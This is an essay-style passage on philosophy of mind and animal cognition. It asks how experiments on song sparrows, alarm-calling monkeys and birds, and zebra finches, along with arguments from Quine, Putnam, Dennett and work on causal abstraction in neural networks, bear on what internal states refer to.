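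If the sparrow's B-state means both "a rival has sung B" and "sing B", it can be true or false, and in either case the sparrow may or may not carry it out.

| | He replies with B | He replies with another song |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has sung B | True and carried out | True but not carried out |
| No rival has sung B | False but carried out | False and not carried out |

An experimenter could test whether the B-state contains an instruction by looking at occasions when the sparrow hears B but answers with another shared song. If something overrode the instruction, the sparrow should still be more ready than usual to sing B, and might, for example, start it sooner when the rival sings again. If the state is just as strong but the sparrow shows no such readiness, "sing B" probably isn't part of the state's content. The descriptive part needs different evidence, such as whether the sparrow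 revises the state when he discovers that the song wasn't B.

If the sparrow's B-state directs him to sing, at least part of it is probably outside his mirror neurons. These neurons look well suited to be the physical basis of such a state because they are active both when he hears the song and when he sings it. But the activity that Hamaguchi and colleagues measured fits a copy of the motor command, which HVC sends to the pathway involved in learning and adjusting song, and a neuron can carry a copy of a command without giving the command.

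### Properties that never come apart

Cue conflict works only if the experimenter can separate the candidates and the system responds differently when she does. She can separate food from small dark moving things with pellets, but the frog's response stays the same. This shows that the frog isn't sensitive to the difference, which both Millikan and Neander already believed.

Jerry Fodor imagined an environment in which all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Natural selection could not then favour a response to flies over a response to small dark moving things. An experimenter could still present a pellet, but that would only show what frogs respond to now. The two properties would still have always occurred together in the frogs' evolutionary history. Neander can answer that frogs aren't sensitive to whether something belongs to the biological group of flies, and Millikan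 that what mattered was food, but these answers return to the disagreement between them.

Some properties can't be separated even in the laboratory. Every type B song is also an unbroken series of the parts of a type B song, so no loudspeaker could play one without the other. Likewise, a closed figure made of straight lines has three sides whenever it has three angles. Every recording, ablation, swap and decoy gives the same result whichever of two such properties a state refers to.

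One response is to accept that there is no fact about which property the state refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bergman's proposal that content in the frog's case is mildly indeterminate, rather like the boundary of a vague word. This could explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* objects that few people want to say there is no answer to whether certain dragonfly neurons represent prey, a flying insect or a black dot, even if they argue about which it is. The same reasoning would also put in doubt whether many states in the human brain have determinate content.

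That objection is more persuasive for prey and black dots, which an experimenter can separate, than for properties that are inseparable. For inseparable properties, how a system builds its states might matter. A person who recognises triangles by counting sides uses her idea of a side, and she could do so without any idea of an angle. Her state for three-sided figures therefore has different connections from the state of someone who counts angles, although both people accept exactly the same figures. R, by contrast, is a single state that is either active or inactive, and nothing in it corresponds to a whole song as opposed to a series of its parts.

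## Testing the category when the thing is absent

Every test so far has given the sparrow or the network something to respond to. Even a hidden loudspeaker makes a sound, and that sound may be enough to explain the sparrow's behaviour. In *detached use*, by contrast, a state guides behaviour while nothing from the thing it refers to is reaching the senses. Some philosophers think this separates a state that refers from one that is only a response to a trigger.

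A woman who has left her keys in a café can go back for them even though she cannot see or hear them, so light from the keys does not explain why she turns round. She succeeds because of where the keys are, which counts against the proximal candidates. If the state guiding her were about a pattern of light at her eyes, it would be false until she reached the café, and its content would not explain why acting on it worked.

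### Whether reference requires detachment

The philosopher John Haugeland made detachment a condition of representation in 1991. In his view, a system represents things only if it has to adjust its behaviour to something that isn't always reliably present to it, and does so by using an inner state to stand in for the missing signal. The stand-in must also belong to a wider scheme that allows related stand-ins for related things. A plant that turns its leaves to follow the sun doesn't need to represent the sun, because the sunlight itself can guide the turning.

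Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio developed the idea in 1994, in reply to researchers who hoped to explain intelligent behaviour without inner representations. They argued that these researchers' favourite examples, such as simple mobile robots, were too easy, and that other problems are *representation-hungry*. Some of these problems, such as planning next year's holiday, involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. Others, such as picking out the valuable objects in a room, involve things that may be in plain view but have no simple physical feature in common. So a state that sorts songs while they are playing could still have to be a representation, if the songs in a class have no simple feature in common. R doesn't meet that condition if a short opening note is enough to activate it.

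The main argument against requiring detachment comes from perception. Seeing a cup on the table is one of the clearest cases of a state that is about something, and it depends on light from the cup the whole time. Tyler Burge holds that a perceptual state picks out this cup, and not an identical one next door, partly because this cup is causing it. The present stimulus therefore helps establish the reference. Burge's evidence for perception is constancy, which a system can have without any detached use.

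Clark later thought that Haugeland's condition was too strong. His example in *Being There* (1997) was a group of cells in a rat's brain that carry information about which way its head is facing. The rat's body may supply this information continuously, so perhaps the cells never work without it. It still seems useful to say that the cells represent the direction of the head, because this helps explain how other parts of the brain use their activity.

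Even a very simple mechanism can give a system detached use. Suppose the builders of the invented network add a loop that holds R's value through five seconds of silence, and the network gives its label only after the silence. It still labels 85% of the recordings correctly. If the builders switch R during the silence, the label switches too, so R controls the output after the song has stopped. But a lift button also stays lit after someone presses it, until the lift comes. Ramsey's objection that a state may be only a relay therefore still applies when the state holds its value for a while.

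Detached use therefore seems to be good evidence for reference but a poor requirement. The evidence is stronger when the state does more than persist, for example when it leads to different behaviour in different circumstances, all of it suited to the absent thing. R has no detached use without the loop, but that alone doesn't show that R refers to nothing.

### Alarm calls and functional reference

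Biologists studying alarm calls arrived at a similar question. The best-known of these calls are the ones vervet monkeys give for different predators, which Thomas Struhsaker described in 1967. In a study published in 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recordings of the calls to wild vervets when no predator was there. *Linguistic prerequisites in the primate lineage* (Zuberbühler, 2005) reports that the monkeys responded as if they had seen the predator themselves, for example by looking up after an eagle call and down after a snake call.

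Suzuki points out in *Animal linguistics* that, instead of working like words, the calls could each express a different kind of fear, an idea that goes back to Darwin. A listener might then look up after one call and down after another without having any state about eagles or snakes.

In 1993 Joseph Macedonia and Christopher Evans proposed a way to classify such calls without settling what goes on in the animals' minds. A signal is *functionally referential* if it meets two criteria:

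- **Production:** the things that cause animals to give the signal all belong to one class, such as eagles.
- **Perception:** the signal is enough to produce the appropriate response by itself, without the thing or any other cue to it.

The vervet playbacks were evidence for the second criterion, but the two criteria do not distinguish between very different mechanisms. Zuberbühler notes that a honeybee's dance leads other bees to food they haven't found themselves, so it meets the criteria as well as a monkey's call does. The bees might simply be responding to physical features of the dance.

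Brandon Wheeler and Julia Fischer argued in 2012 that biologists should give up the concept of functional reference. Animals often give the same call in more than one kind of situation, and listeners combine a call with what else they know about the circumstances. Wheeler and Fischer also thought the concept did little to explain how language evolved, because it left out the mental processes involved. They preferred to study how listeners work out what a signal means.

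Andrea Scarantino and Zanna Clay replied in 2015 that a signal can be functionally referential even if its effect varies with the context, as long as the signal and the context together carry information about something in the world. This seems right about reference in general. The English word "there" refers to a place, even though which place it refers to depends on the occasion.

An experiment on Diana monkeys gives an example of such variation. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, these monkeys live alongside Campbell's monkeys, whose males sometimes give a pair of low "booms" about half a minute before their alarm calls. The males do this when there is no immediate danger, for example after a tree has fallen. Zuberbühler played the same Campbell's alarm calls to wild groups of Diana monkeys, either alone or 25 seconds after two booms. Seven to nine groups heard each version. Females gave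 significantly fewer alarm calls of their own when the booms came first.

The effect of the booms counts against the Campbell's monkeys' alarm calls being referential under the original perception criterion, since the response depends on more than the call, but it need not under Scarantino and Clay's criterion. The effect also shows that something in the listener outlasts the booms and changes what she does 25 seconds later. That could be a state about falling trees and the like, or a temporary damping of her response to alarms.

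### What the call refers to and what the listener's state refers to

Functional reference is a property of signals, and a signal can refer to something even if the caller's or listener's state doesn't. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996) argue that monkeys' calls carry information about the caller's current state but that monkeys don't call in order to inform others. Listeners learn what tends to go with a call, so a monkey that hears an eagle call may enter a state about an eagle even if the caller was only frightened. A call could also meet both of Macedonia and Evans's criteria without any monkey having a state about eagles, if eagles cause the call and the call causes monkeys to run for cover.

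The song sparrow is the reverse case. Song B isn't functionally referential, but a listener's B-state could still be about songs of that type.

A listener may also have more than one relevant state. When a bird hears a snake alarm, one state could classify the sound as that kind of call and lead to a second state about snakes. Evidence for the second state doesn't show that the first refers to snakes. The first might be about the call, just as someone's recognition of the spoken word "snake" is about the word.

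### Japanese tits and a moving stick

*Alarm calls evoke a visual search image of a predator in birds* (Suzuki, 2018) tests whether an alarm call can make a bird picture the predator. Japanese tits give a particular call when they meet a snake. Suzuki attracted wild tits by playing this call, then used thin string to move a wooden stick nearby. He reasoned that if the call had brought a snake to mind, the birds should respond to something that only resembled one.

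| Call played | Movement of the stick | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Snake alarm | Like a snake, along a tree trunk | Approach |
| General alarm | Like a snake, along a tree trunk | No approach |
| Call that gathers other tits | Like a snake, along a tree trunk | No approach |
| Snake alarm | Like a snake, on the ground | Approach |
| General alarm | Like a snake, on the ground | No approach |
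| Snake alarm | Swinging in a low shrub | No approach |

The trials with other calls show that hearing another tit, or being alarmed, isn't enough to make a tit approach a winding stick. The trials with a swinging stick show that the snake alarm doesn't simply make tits curious about anything that moves.

The tits' approach to the stick depended on the snake alarm both when the stick was on a trunk and when it was on the ground. This should not have happened if the alarm only made a tit look down and notice the stick, and the sight of the stick then set off the approach, in a chain of fixed actions with no image of a snake. Suzuki takes the result as evidence that the birds had a search image before they saw anything like a snake.

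The call might instead lower the threshold for approaching anything long that moves in a winding way, so that call and movement together set off a response that neither sets off alone. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require the call to evoke an image of a snake. In Suzuki's design, the calls were playing when the birds approached the stick, so the two stimuli together might explain the approach. Although no snake was present, the birds never had to rely on an inner state alone. The experimenter could make them do so by stopping the calls and waiting a few minutes before moving the stick.

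The birds' behaviour near the stick is suggestive but ambiguous. Tits that find a real snake usually hover over it with their wings and tails spread. According to Kyoto University's *Visualizing danger from songbird warning calls* (2018), the birds came close to the stick but did not display, and Suzuki suggested that they might have realised it wasn't a snake. If so, the state that brought them was false, and they corrected it after a closer look. Alternatively, the birds might need to see more snake-like features to display than to approach.

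### One call, several responses

How tits behave when there is no stick is better evidence against a simple trigger. *Assessment of predation risk through referential communication in incubating birds* reports that females incubating eggs in nestboxes left at once when they heard the snake alarm, and all of them then looked at the ground. When they heard the general alarm, which tits use for crows and martens among other predators, most stayed inside and looked out of the entrance. These responses suit the predators, because a snake can enter the box and kill the female, whereas crows and martens have to attack from outside. Tits that are already outside when they hear a snake alarm look at the ground near the nesting tree or into the nest cavity.

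The call may activate a single state about snakes, and the bird's circumstances then determine what she does. Or she may have a separate rule for each situation, such as "inside the nest, flee" and "outside, look down". Both explanations fit what the birds do, but they predict different things about learning.

Suppose a tit has three signs of a snake (seeing one, hearing another tit's snake alarm and hearing another species' alarm) and four possible responses (fleeing, looking at the ground, checking the cavity and approaching a winding object). Linking each sign directly to each response would take 3 × 4, or 12, links. If all three signs lead to one state, and that state leads to all four responses, the tit needs only 3 + 4, or 7. The more important advantage comes when she learns a new sign, because she can link it once to the shared state and get all four responses instead of having to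 learn each one separately.

An experimenter could repeatedly play a new sound when tits outside the nest encounter a snake, then play it for the first time in the nest, to a female on her eggs. If she fled at once, and didn't flee from other unfamiliar sounds, it would be hard to explain her response by a habit learned outside. Coal tits offer a similar opportunity in nature, because they live alongside Japanese tits in some mountain forests and listen to their alarms. In a 2020 experiment, coal tits too approached a snake-like stick when they heard the Japanese tits' snake alarm, but not other calls. Suzuki thinks they probably learned by association what the call goes with, though nobody has confirmed this.

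Passing the test would show that the signs lead to a common state, but that state might be a kind of fear that only snakes normally cause. General fear is an unlikely explanation, because the general alarm did not make tits approach the stick. Fear specific to snakes is harder to rule out, but it may be compatible with the state being about snakes. A state that snakes normally cause, and that prepares a bird in several ways for a snake, already does most of what we would expect of a state about snakes.

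There is little comparable evidence from apes. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls, elicit affect-based and object-based mental representations in a bonobo* distinguishes between the two possibilities, emotion and object, but its title indicates that the result comes from a single animal.

### Diana monkeys and two signs of an eagle

Diana monkeys provide a test with the delay that Suzuki's experiment lacked. They have different alarm calls for crowned eagles and leopards, which both hunt them. The calls could reflect how urgent the danger is, so Zuberbühler varied the urgency by moving the loudspeaker that played eagle shrieks or leopard growls to wild groups. It was about 25 or 75 metres away in one set of trials, and about 2 or 30 metres off the ground in another. Five to seven groups heard each version. The monkeys gave the alarm that matched the type of predator,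 regardless of the distance or height.

*Conceptual semantics in a nonhuman primate* (Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth, 1999) then tested what information listeners take from an alarm. The experimenters played each group one sound, the *prime*, and after five minutes of silence a second, the *probe*, both from the same hidden loudspeaker. The table shows the trials in which the probe was an eagle's shriek. The experimenters also ran matching trials with leopard sounds.

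| Prime | Probe | Same kind of sound? | Same predator? | Females' alarm calls to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle shriek | Eagle shriek | Yes | Yes | Few |
| Male's eagle alarm | Eagle shriek | No | Yes | Few |
| Male's leopard alarm | Eagle shriek | No | No | Many |

The middle row matters most because an eagle's shriek sounds nothing like a male monkey's alarm, yet the monkeys behaved as if they already knew about the eagle. If they had only been getting used to a sound, the shriek should have alarmed them as much as ever. In a later version of the experiment, a male Campbell's monkey's eagle alarm had the same effect, although it sounds very different from a Diana monkey's.

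But the monkeys may have become used to their own response rather than to the eagle. Zuberbühler reports elsewhere that females give their own eagle call in answer to both eagle shrieks and male eagle alarms. In the first two rows, they had probably given that call five minutes earlier and might have been less ready to give it again. In the third row they had given their leopard call instead, which would not have had this effect on their eagle call. That difference would produce the same pattern without any lasting state about an eagle.

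An expectation about sounds could also explain this result. Shrieks and eagle alarms often occur close together in the forest, so a monkey that hears the alarm may come to expect a shriek. The shriek would then startle it less, even if it had no state about the eagle. Suzuki points out that the monkeys had to connect two sounds, whereas the tits in his experiment had to connect a sound with something they saw.

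Experimenters could reduce both problems by playing the male's alarm, waiting five minutes and then showing the monkeys a model eagle. Expecting shrieks wouldn't make the model less surprising. They could also measure how quickly the monkeys looked up, to check whether the monkeys had only tired of calling. A monkey that expects an eagle might look up sooner even if it calls less, but one that has only tired of calling has no reason to.

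Guinea fowl give the same alarm for leopards and for human poachers. In a further experiment, Zuberbühler found that Diana monkeys responded to this alarm differently depending on which of the two had caused it, and he concluded that they were attending to the call's likely cause. The alarm therefore can't trigger a fixed response in the monkeys, but they could have learned by association how to respond to each combination of sounds.

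### Calls that zebra finches mix up

Julie Elie, Frédéric Theunissen and colleagues used zebra finches' mistakes as evidence in a study published in *Science* in September 2025. Elie had sorted the finches' calls into 11 types and recorded what the birds were doing when they gave or heard each one. The researchers then tested whether the birds sorted the calls the same way, as Sanders describes in an account for the University of California. A finch heard calls in random order, drawn from about 8,000 recordings of more than 30 birds. Only one type of call led to seeds, and the finch could peck a button to skip the others. Twelve birds completed 73,329 trials, according to *Zebra finches reveal a new level of vocal intelligence* (2025), and they classified every type better than chance. They rarely heard the same recording twice, so they couldn't succeed by memorising them.

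The finches' mistakes were more informative than their successes. Zebra finches use a soft "tet" to keep in touch with birds nearby and a loud distance call when they are out of each other's sight. They sometimes confused these two calls, which sound quite different, but seldom confused the tet with the "thuk", an alarm call that sounds much like it. To compare the whole repertoire, the researchers made one map of the calls from their acoustics, using a classifier, and another from the birds' choices. Calls with similar uses were closer together on the second map.

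This is hard to explain if the birds compared only sounds. The reward depended on call type alone, so they had no reason to consider what the calls are for, and considering it made them less accurate. The situations in which finches use these calls were also absent. For example, a bird choosing which calls to skip wasn't trying to find a partner that had flown out of sight. Yet something it had learned from such situations affected its choices.

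The acoustic map could be wrong about which calls sound alike to a finch. A classifier may give weight to features that finches ignore, or miss some that they hear. People also hear the difference between the tet and the distance call, so that example doesn't depend only on the classifier, but human hearing may differ from a finch's too.

Association could also explain the confusion. Finches often answer both kinds of contact call. If each call makes a listener ready to answer, the bird may confuse the two because of that shared readiness. The shared state could then be an instruction to answer rather than a description of where the other bird is, and the experiment doesn't show which.

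It does provide evidence of a category that unites very different sounds. Grouping such sounds is the second kind of problem that Clark and Toribio called representation-hungry. A state that occurs for both calls can't simply be tracking a shared pitch or duration. Theunissen and Elie are now recording from the birds' brains during the task to find out where calls with similar meanings produce similar activity.

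### Answering with a different shared song

All of these experiments used calls, but how a song sparrow replies to song may also depend on something it isn't hearing at the time. When a neighbour sings B, a sparrow can reply with A, another song the two birds share, instead of replying with B (a type match). Beecher and colleagues call this *repertoire matching*.

If a sparrow has nine songs, shares three of them with his neighbour, and replies at random when the neighbour sings one of those three, he will sing the same song back (a type match) one time in nine (11%), another shared song (a repertoire match) two times in nine (22%), and an unshared song two times in three. In *The social interaction role of song in song sparrows* (Burt and Beecher, 2008), established neighbours made type matches about 10% of the time, no more often than chance, but consistently made repertoire matches. New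 neighbours usually replied to a shared song with a type match in April, soon after settling their boundary, and with a repertoire match a month and a half later.

Another experiment used a loudspeaker to simulate a neighbour's replies to singing sparrows. Each sparrow heard a type match on one day and a repertoire match on another. The sparrows reacted more aggressively to the type match.

Resemblance can explain a type match, because a sparrow could follow the rule "sing whatever sounds most like what you just heard". Sparrows do something like this with unfamiliar songs. When Burt and Beecher played them songs that began with two buzzes or with a trill that sped up, the birds replied more often than expected by chance with a song of their own that began the same way. But a sparrow following this rule would never produce a repertoire match, because when the neighbour sings B, the sparrow's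 own B resembles it much more than his A does.

To choose A, he needs to know something about what else this neighbour sings. He can't get that from the sound of B alone, because song sparrows' songs have no vocal signature that identifies the singer. Burt and Beecher conclude that a sparrow has to memorise all of a neighbour's songs to recognise him. The neighbour's A therefore helps to determine the reply even though it isn't sounding, which looks like detached use.

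A learned association could still explain this. Song sparrows repeat one song several times and then switch to another, so a sparrow will often have heard A follow B from the same side of his territory. Hearing B from there might prime him for A, which might make him sing his own version of A. Or he may have learned that replying to B with A tends to prevent escalation. Either way, the active state could be his own motor programme for A and not represent the neighbour's song at all.

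The change over the season rules out one fixed reply to each song, but not a set of associations whose strength depends on how settled the boundary is. An experimenter could test whether a sparrow expects certain songs from a neighbour by borrowing the design of the Diana monkey experiments. Suppose a loudspeaker stands at a corner where the sparrow's territory meets two others. One neighbour sings A and B but not D, and the other sings D but neither A nor B. The experimenter plays B or D, waits a few minutes and then plays A.

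| Prime | Probe | If the sparrow expects a particular neighbour's songs |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | Weak reaction, because the same neighbour sings both |
| D | A | Stronger reaction, because this neighbour doesn't sing A |

The probe is the same in both rows, so a difference in the sparrow's reaction couldn't come from the sound of A or from where it was played. The result would also be harder to explain by a motor programme, because the experimenter measures his reaction to a song rather than his choice of reply. A learned link between hearing B and hearing A could still explain it. To test for such a link, the experimenter could choose two songs that the neighbour sings but that the sparrow has never heard close together. She would need to have recorded the neighbour thoroughly enough to know which songs qualify.

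### Pairs that sparrows settle between themselves

A reply depends even less on resemblance if the two birds share no songs. Burt and Beecher propose that such birds might settle on arbitrary pairs, so that one bird's song E counts as a match for the other's song Z, although the songs sound nothing alike. They call this *conventional matching*.

Their best example is a pair of captive males, RY90 and RY94, that had lived near each other for ten years. RY90 had eight song types and RY94 had seven, with none in common. Over 22 days, the researchers recorded 10,568 songs and counted how often each bird switched to a given song in reply to each of the other's songs. Most replies followed fixed pairs, whereas random replies would have been spread across all the possible combinations. The pairs worked in both directions, so if RY94 answered song A with song B, RY90 answered B with A. Because RY90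 had one more song type than RY94, he used two of his to answer one of RY94's. When the researchers removed one bird and played his songs from a computer, the other still gave the expected replies.

Eight pairs of two-year-old birds showed less of this. Some didn't match at all, while others used conventional matches for only part of their repertoires, and one bird's preference didn't always have a counterpart in the other. The older pair may be unusual, because both birds were raised in the laboratory and were exceptionally aggressive. Burt and Beecher had not observed conventional matching in the wild and described it as a tentative hypothesis.

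These replies are in one respect better evidence than repertoire matching, because only the birds' history together, and nothing in the sounds, explains why a song goes with its partner. But we would also expect such replies from habit. A bird that has sung E after Z thousands of times may do so again because he has done it before, and his E-song need not express anything about Z. The pairs work both ways, but this is only weak evidence against habit, since each bird hears both songs in both orders and can learn his own half of each exchange.

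The habit explanation would be less convincing if birds treated a new conventional match as a match in other ways too. Burt and Beecher predict that wild sparrows will respond more aggressively to a conventional match than to other songs, but a bird could have learned this response separately if conventional matches had led to fights. A more demanding test would use birds like CC and HR, a young pair that shared two songs and made type matches with them. Once such a pair had also settled on a conventional match, the experimenter could play the sounds of an approaching rival through a loudspeaker only after type matches. If a bird then became more aggressive the first time he heard the conventional match, without becoming more aggressive towards other songs, the two kinds of match would seem to lead to the same internal state. That state would be about the rival having matched him, not about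 either song.

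## Checking that the verdict does not depend on an observer's reading

Suppose that experiment succeeds, and the researcher reports that the sparrow has a state about being matched by a rival. Other descriptions might fit her results equally well. If she only picked the one she liked best, she could correct that fault in her method. But several philosophers argue that without some observer's reading, there is nothing for her description to be right or wrong about. If so, no experiment can remove the constitutive interpreter.

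### Quine's rabbit

W. V. Quine gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is visiting people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but whenever a rabbit is present, so are its attached parts and a brief stage of its life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage. To ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, she first has to translate the local word for "same". If she translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the speakers' answers fit "rabbit part" just as well.

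Quine held that several translations would still fit even if the linguist knew everything about how these people would speak in any circumstances, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. "Gavagai" then refers to rabbits only relative to a translation manual, and somebody has to choose the manual. Quine thought the same was true of our own words.

Gareth Evans replied to Quine in 1975 that the way words combine can narrow the choice of translations. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", speakers should be willing to call a brown rabbit's white foot a white gavagai. If they use "white gavagai" only for white rabbits, translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" explains their usage more simply. A defender of Quine can keep "rabbit part" by retranslating "white" as "part of a white animal", but this makes the translation manual more complicated, and nothing in the speakers corresponds to the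 added complication.

This reply doesn't help with R, because R doesn't combine with anything. R may well be indeterminate between whole songs and series of their parts, but it doesn't follow that an interpreter supplies its meaning, since a researcher who writes "song" hasn't removed the indeterminacy. Quine's argument is a good reason to expect some indeterminacy in what category states refer to, but it doesn't show that their reference depends on a reader.

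### Three birds and a permutation

Hilary Putnam's argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) allows much stranger alternatives than rabbit parts. Suppose a world contains only three birds, and its language has three names, the word "sings" and the word "chases". Birds 1 and 2 sing, and bird 1 chases bird 3. We can reinterpret every word at once by replacing each bird with the next one in a circle, so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1.

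| Word | Intended reference | Shifted reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Ash" | Bird 1 | Bird 2 |
| "Birch" | Bird 2 | Bird 3 |
| "Cedar" | Bird 3 | Bird 1 |
| "sings" | Birds 1 and 2 | Birds 2 and 3 |
| "chases" | 1 chasing 3 | The pair 2 and 1, in that order |

"Ash sings" is true on the intended reading because bird 1 is one of the singers. It is also true on the shifted reading, because bird 2 is one of the birds that "sings" now picks out. "Cedar sings" is false on both readings, and "Ash chases Cedar" is true on both. In general, if π is the shift, a bird x falls under a word F exactly when π(x) falls under the shifted word:

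x ∈ F if and only if π(x) ∈ π(F).

Every sentence in the language therefore keeps its truth value. Putnam's version preserves truth values in every possible situation, not just the actual one. So even someone who knew which sentences would be true in each possible situation couldn't work out from this what the words refer to.

The same trick works on the invented network if the 200 test recordings are arranged in a circle. On the intended reading, R being active means that the present recording is of type A. On the shifted reading, it means that the *next* recording is one that follows a type A recording. Both readings are true in exactly the same cases, so R is right 90 times and wrong 20 times either way. Putnam's argument therefore doesn't change when R is wrong, but it casts doubt on the claim about what R is wrong about.

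One answer is that the present recording causes R's activity and the next one doesn't. Putnam argued that "causes" is another word in the researcher's theory, so a shift can change what it refers to as well. David Lewis and others replied that causation itself would fix reference, not anyone's sentence about causation. That seems right, and the builders can check what causes R's activity by replacing the next recording with a different one and seeing that R stays the same. Causation still doesn't decide between proximal and distal candidates, but it does rule out the next recording. Putnam's argument also applies to the researcher's own words, including "song" and "neuron", so even if it succeeded, it wouldn't show that a network's states depend on interpreters in a way that her thoughts don't.

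### Content as the best prediction

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett observed that someone playing against a chess computer predicts its moves by asking what a player who knew the rules and wanted to win would do, without thinking about circuits. He held that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and that their content is whatever the best such predictions assign to them.

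Dennett gives the example of a drinks machine built to accept US quarters. It also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight, which is an error in the United States. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to sell drinks for the local coin, the same internal state that the coin triggers is correct. Dennett thought no deeper fact determines what the state means during the move, and that human minds differ from the machine only in complexity.

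In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than listing all of it, whether or not anybody has found that description. So a sparrow's states could have content that no observer had ever assigned, because the interpreter is only hypothetical. It would therefore be unfair to reply that calling something a believer doesn't make it one.

What counts as "best" depends partly on observers' choices. If we suppose that the invented network aims to sort songs by type, we correctly predict 170 of its 200 answers, and if we suppose that it aims to sort them by opening note, we predict 195. Dennett's test therefore favours the note on these recordings, but it might favour the type on recordings that separated notes from types. Observers do not decide which prediction does better on a given set of recordings, but they do choose the set and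 how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description. Dennett accepted that two observers could make that tradeoff differently without either being mistaken.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, who treats talk of content in the toad research as a convenient summary, gives a general account of such summaries in "How to Think about Mental Content" (2014). For example, she holds that a scientific theory of vision specifies the mathematical function that some cells compute and the surroundings in which computing it is useful. Words such as "edge" belong to a *gloss*, which connects the mathematics to the ability that scientists wanted to explain. Suppose the cells compute where the light changes sharply. In our surroundings, sharp changes usually mark the edges of objects. If they usually marked shadows, the cells would compute the same function, but "shadow" would be the better gloss.

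As with the toad, the builders could delete "R refers to type A" and still predict every output. But they would still know that R's correlation with song type explains why training strengthened its connection to "A". That fact goes beyond the mathematics and doesn't depend on what the builders find interesting. Egan could accept this and say that calling the relation "reference" adds nothing, but then the observer supplies only the word. Similarly, Baker and colleagues suggest that what counts as a representation may vary with who is studying a system and why, but researchers who mean different things by the word can still each be describing something real. Egan's view is stronger where several relations explain equally well and only our interests favour one of them, as may happen with the frog.

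### A credit score and its interpreters

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what gives the outputs of artificial systems their content. In their example, a bank's network called SmartCredit gives a customer, Lucie, a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. When the bank tells her that the number is an assessment of her creditworthiness, Lucie asks what makes it mean that.

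The network's structure isn't enough to answer her question, because with different training data the same program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation. SmartCredit's programmers trained it on millions of old cases and scored its outputs against human assessors' ratings. Cappelen and Dever are *externalists*, who think content depends partly on things outside the system, such as this history. They argue that existing externalist theories fit human beings too closely. They adapt Saul Kripke's theory, on which a word keeps referring to what its first users anchored it to, by describing anchoring more abstractly, so that a network could do it too.

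A theory can be abstracted in many ways, so Cappelen and Dever need a way to choose. They propose *interpreter-centric knowledge maximization*, which means choosing the abstraction that maximizes the interpreter's knowledge. Timothy Williamson had earlier suggested maximizing the knowledge of the people being interpreted.

If we applied this directly to R, its meaning could depend on what an audience would gain from reading it, which would make the explanation circular. For example, someone who took "R active" to mean "type A" would form 90 true beliefs and 20 false ones, but if she took it to mean "opens with a short note", all 110 would be true.

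But Cappelen and Dever use the principle to choose a theory of content, not to interpret single states. On their view, the bank doesn't make 550 a credit score by treating it as one. The interpreter plays a role only in justifying the choice of one theory over another. She is still a codebreaker, finding content that is already there, if the principle is just a guide to which theory is true. But if the principle is what makes the theory true, she helps determine what the content is, and the account is circular again.

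### Matching a network to an algorithm

Engineers face a version of this problem when they claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Somebody has to supply a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. *Causal abstraction* tests such a mapping by checking whether interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

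Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of items and judges whether the relation within each pair, same or different, is the same for both. Two diamonds and two smiling faces should get a yes. So should two different shapes and two different faces. A matching pair and a mismatched pair should get a no. A small circuit can do this:

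B₁ = same(A₁, A₂)  
B₂ = same(A₃, A₄)  
C = same(B₁, B₂)

Here *same* is 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If a child used this method, some state in her would correspond to B₂, and its content would be something like "those two faces have the same expression".

Let L be the network and H the circuit. For each allowed intervention i on the network, a rule ω picks out the matching intervention on the circuit, and another rule τ translates the network's activations into values of the circuit's variables. The circuit fits if

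τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then applying it to the circuit.

Geiger and colleagues build a small network for which this holds. One unit outputs the amount by which the first item in the first pair exceeds the second, and another outputs the amount by which the second exceeds the first. Both outputs are zero if the items are equal, and only one is zero otherwise, so the mapping sets B₁ to 1 when the outputs are equal. Two more units do the same for the second pair. Suppose the first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer is no. If we replace the values of the first two units with those from a run in which the first pair matched, the network's answer changes to yes. Setting B₁ to 1 in the circuit also changes its answer to yes.

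In networks trained on the task, earlier work by Geiger and others found no separate groups of units that matched B₁ and B₂. The circuit did fit after they rotated the space of a layer's activations, that is, described the layer by weighted sums of its units instead of by individual units.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a second circuit that casts doubt on such translation. One of its variables, D₁, registers whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four items. No variable registers whether the second pair matches, but we can define one as same(D₁, D₂), and it always has the right value. With this definition, interventions on the two circuits agree perfectly. However, to imitate a change to B₁, we have to fix D₁ and rewrite the rule for D₂. We may well doubt that the second circuit has any state about the second pair.

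The disjunction problem returns here. Imagine a network that fits the original circuit except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as a match. By Harding's three criteria, it seems to misrepresent that pair. But we could build the exception into B₂, and the network would then fit the modified circuit without error. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to require preferring some less accurate abstractions to more accurate ones. They suggest this preference might be justified if the larger system treats the network's answer as an error, as on Buckner's theory, or if the simpler algorithm predicts more.

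### Any algorithm that does the job

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the tester may use any mapping at all. Every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as they do for texts and digital images.
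- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activation would produce each possible answer.
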